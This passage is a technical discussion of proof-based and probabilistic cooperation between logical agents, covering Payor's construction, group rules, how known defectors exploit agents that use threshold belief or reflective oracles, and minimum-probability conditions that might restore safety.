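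The members may even be somewhat unreliable. A commenter on Kumar's post considered designs that guarantee only that each member cooperates with probability above some number. If that number is 0.9 and there are three members, additivity gives U a probability above 0.7. Applying the lemma to the sentence "Pr(U) > 0.7" shows that T proves this sentence. Demski pointed out that this conclusion is weaker than U itself, because it gives reason to expect cooperation only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

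Two single Payor agents also cooperate, because their proof uses only Nec and RM. Payor introduced this design in 2023 in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, which calls it the cleanest two-agent construction Payor knows.

### What happens against a defector

A defector can exploit the group rule of *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* if the members' box obeys MNP, as threshold belief does. When T can prove that the third member always defects, U has probability 0, so T proves □U → U vacuously, and the first two members cooperate. Reflective probabilities make this worse, because the members can then be exploited without knowing about the defector. A member that gives U a probability of 0.2 is certain that this is below 0.9, so it is certain of □U → U and cooperates. If it gives U a probability above 0.9, then □U → U is at least as probable, and it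 also cooperates. A member following the rule therefore cooperates unless its probability for U is exactly 0.9, which makes it almost a CooperateBot.

A single Payor agent behaves differently. It cooperates exactly if □(□A → B), where A and B state that the agent and its opponent cooperate. If the opponent is a known defector, B is equivalent to ⊥, so A is equivalent to □¬□A. Reflection then determines the agent's probability for its own cooperation:

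1. Suppose Pr(A) > c. The agent is certain of □A, so ¬□A has probability 0. The agent is certain that this is below c, and therefore certain that A is false. So Pr(A) = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose Pr(A) < c. The agent is certain of ¬□A. It is therefore certain of □¬□A, and hence of A. So Pr(A) = 1, a contradiction.
3. So Pr(A) = c.

The probability of ¬□A must also be exactly c, because any other value would make Pr(A) either 0 or 1. Since the agent cooperates only if that probability is greater than c, it defects. But if c is 0.9, the agent is 90% confident that it will cooperate. Its safety also depends on how it treats ties, because if belief required a probability of at least c, the same argument would give the same probabilities and the agent would cooperate with the defector.

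This tie can affect what an agent does if the agent uses a reflective oracle, which may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold. *probabilistic logic less than greater than oracles*, an unfinished draft whose author warns of likely errors, proposes using reflective oracles in place of threshold belief. It claims that they satisfy RM, but this can fail at a tie, where the oracle may answer yes about x and no about a consequence of x that has the same probability. By the argument in steps 1 to 3, a Payor agent that uses such an oracle must cooperate with a known defector with probability exactly c, so if c is 0.9, the defector exploits it nine times out of ten.

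### Conditions that might restore safety

An obvious remedy for the group rule is to require a minimum probability of success, so that each member cooperates only if □(□U → U) holds and Pr(U) > d, for some d below c. If T proves that one member defects, then U has probability 0 and the others defect too.

However, T can then no longer prove that a group of rule-followers cooperates. This problem affects any rule F(U) that tests only the sentence U. If the rule provably rejects every refutable U, then T ⊢ ¬F(⊥), so T ⊢ ⊥ ↔ F(⊥). A lemma stating that T proves U whenever T ⊢ U ↔ F(U) would therefore imply that T proves ⊥. With ordinary provability, Critch's rule avoids this conflict because T cannot prove that the rule rejects ⊥.

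Members with shared reflective probabilities can still cooperate under the revised rule if they start with some confidence in one another. If Pr(U) > d, they are certain that Pr(U) > d, so the added condition makes no difference to them. If they are also certain of Demski's axioms, it follows from the lemma that they are certain of U.

The members take less risk when d is higher. Suppose the third member might be a defector, and the others give U a probability of 0.3. With d = 0.05 they cooperate and have a 70% chance of being exploited, whereas with d = 0.5 they defect. Raising d to c gives the most protection, but it reduces the rule to a FairBot's, because □U already implies □(□U → U). Members who start out doubting one another would then have no reason to cooperate.
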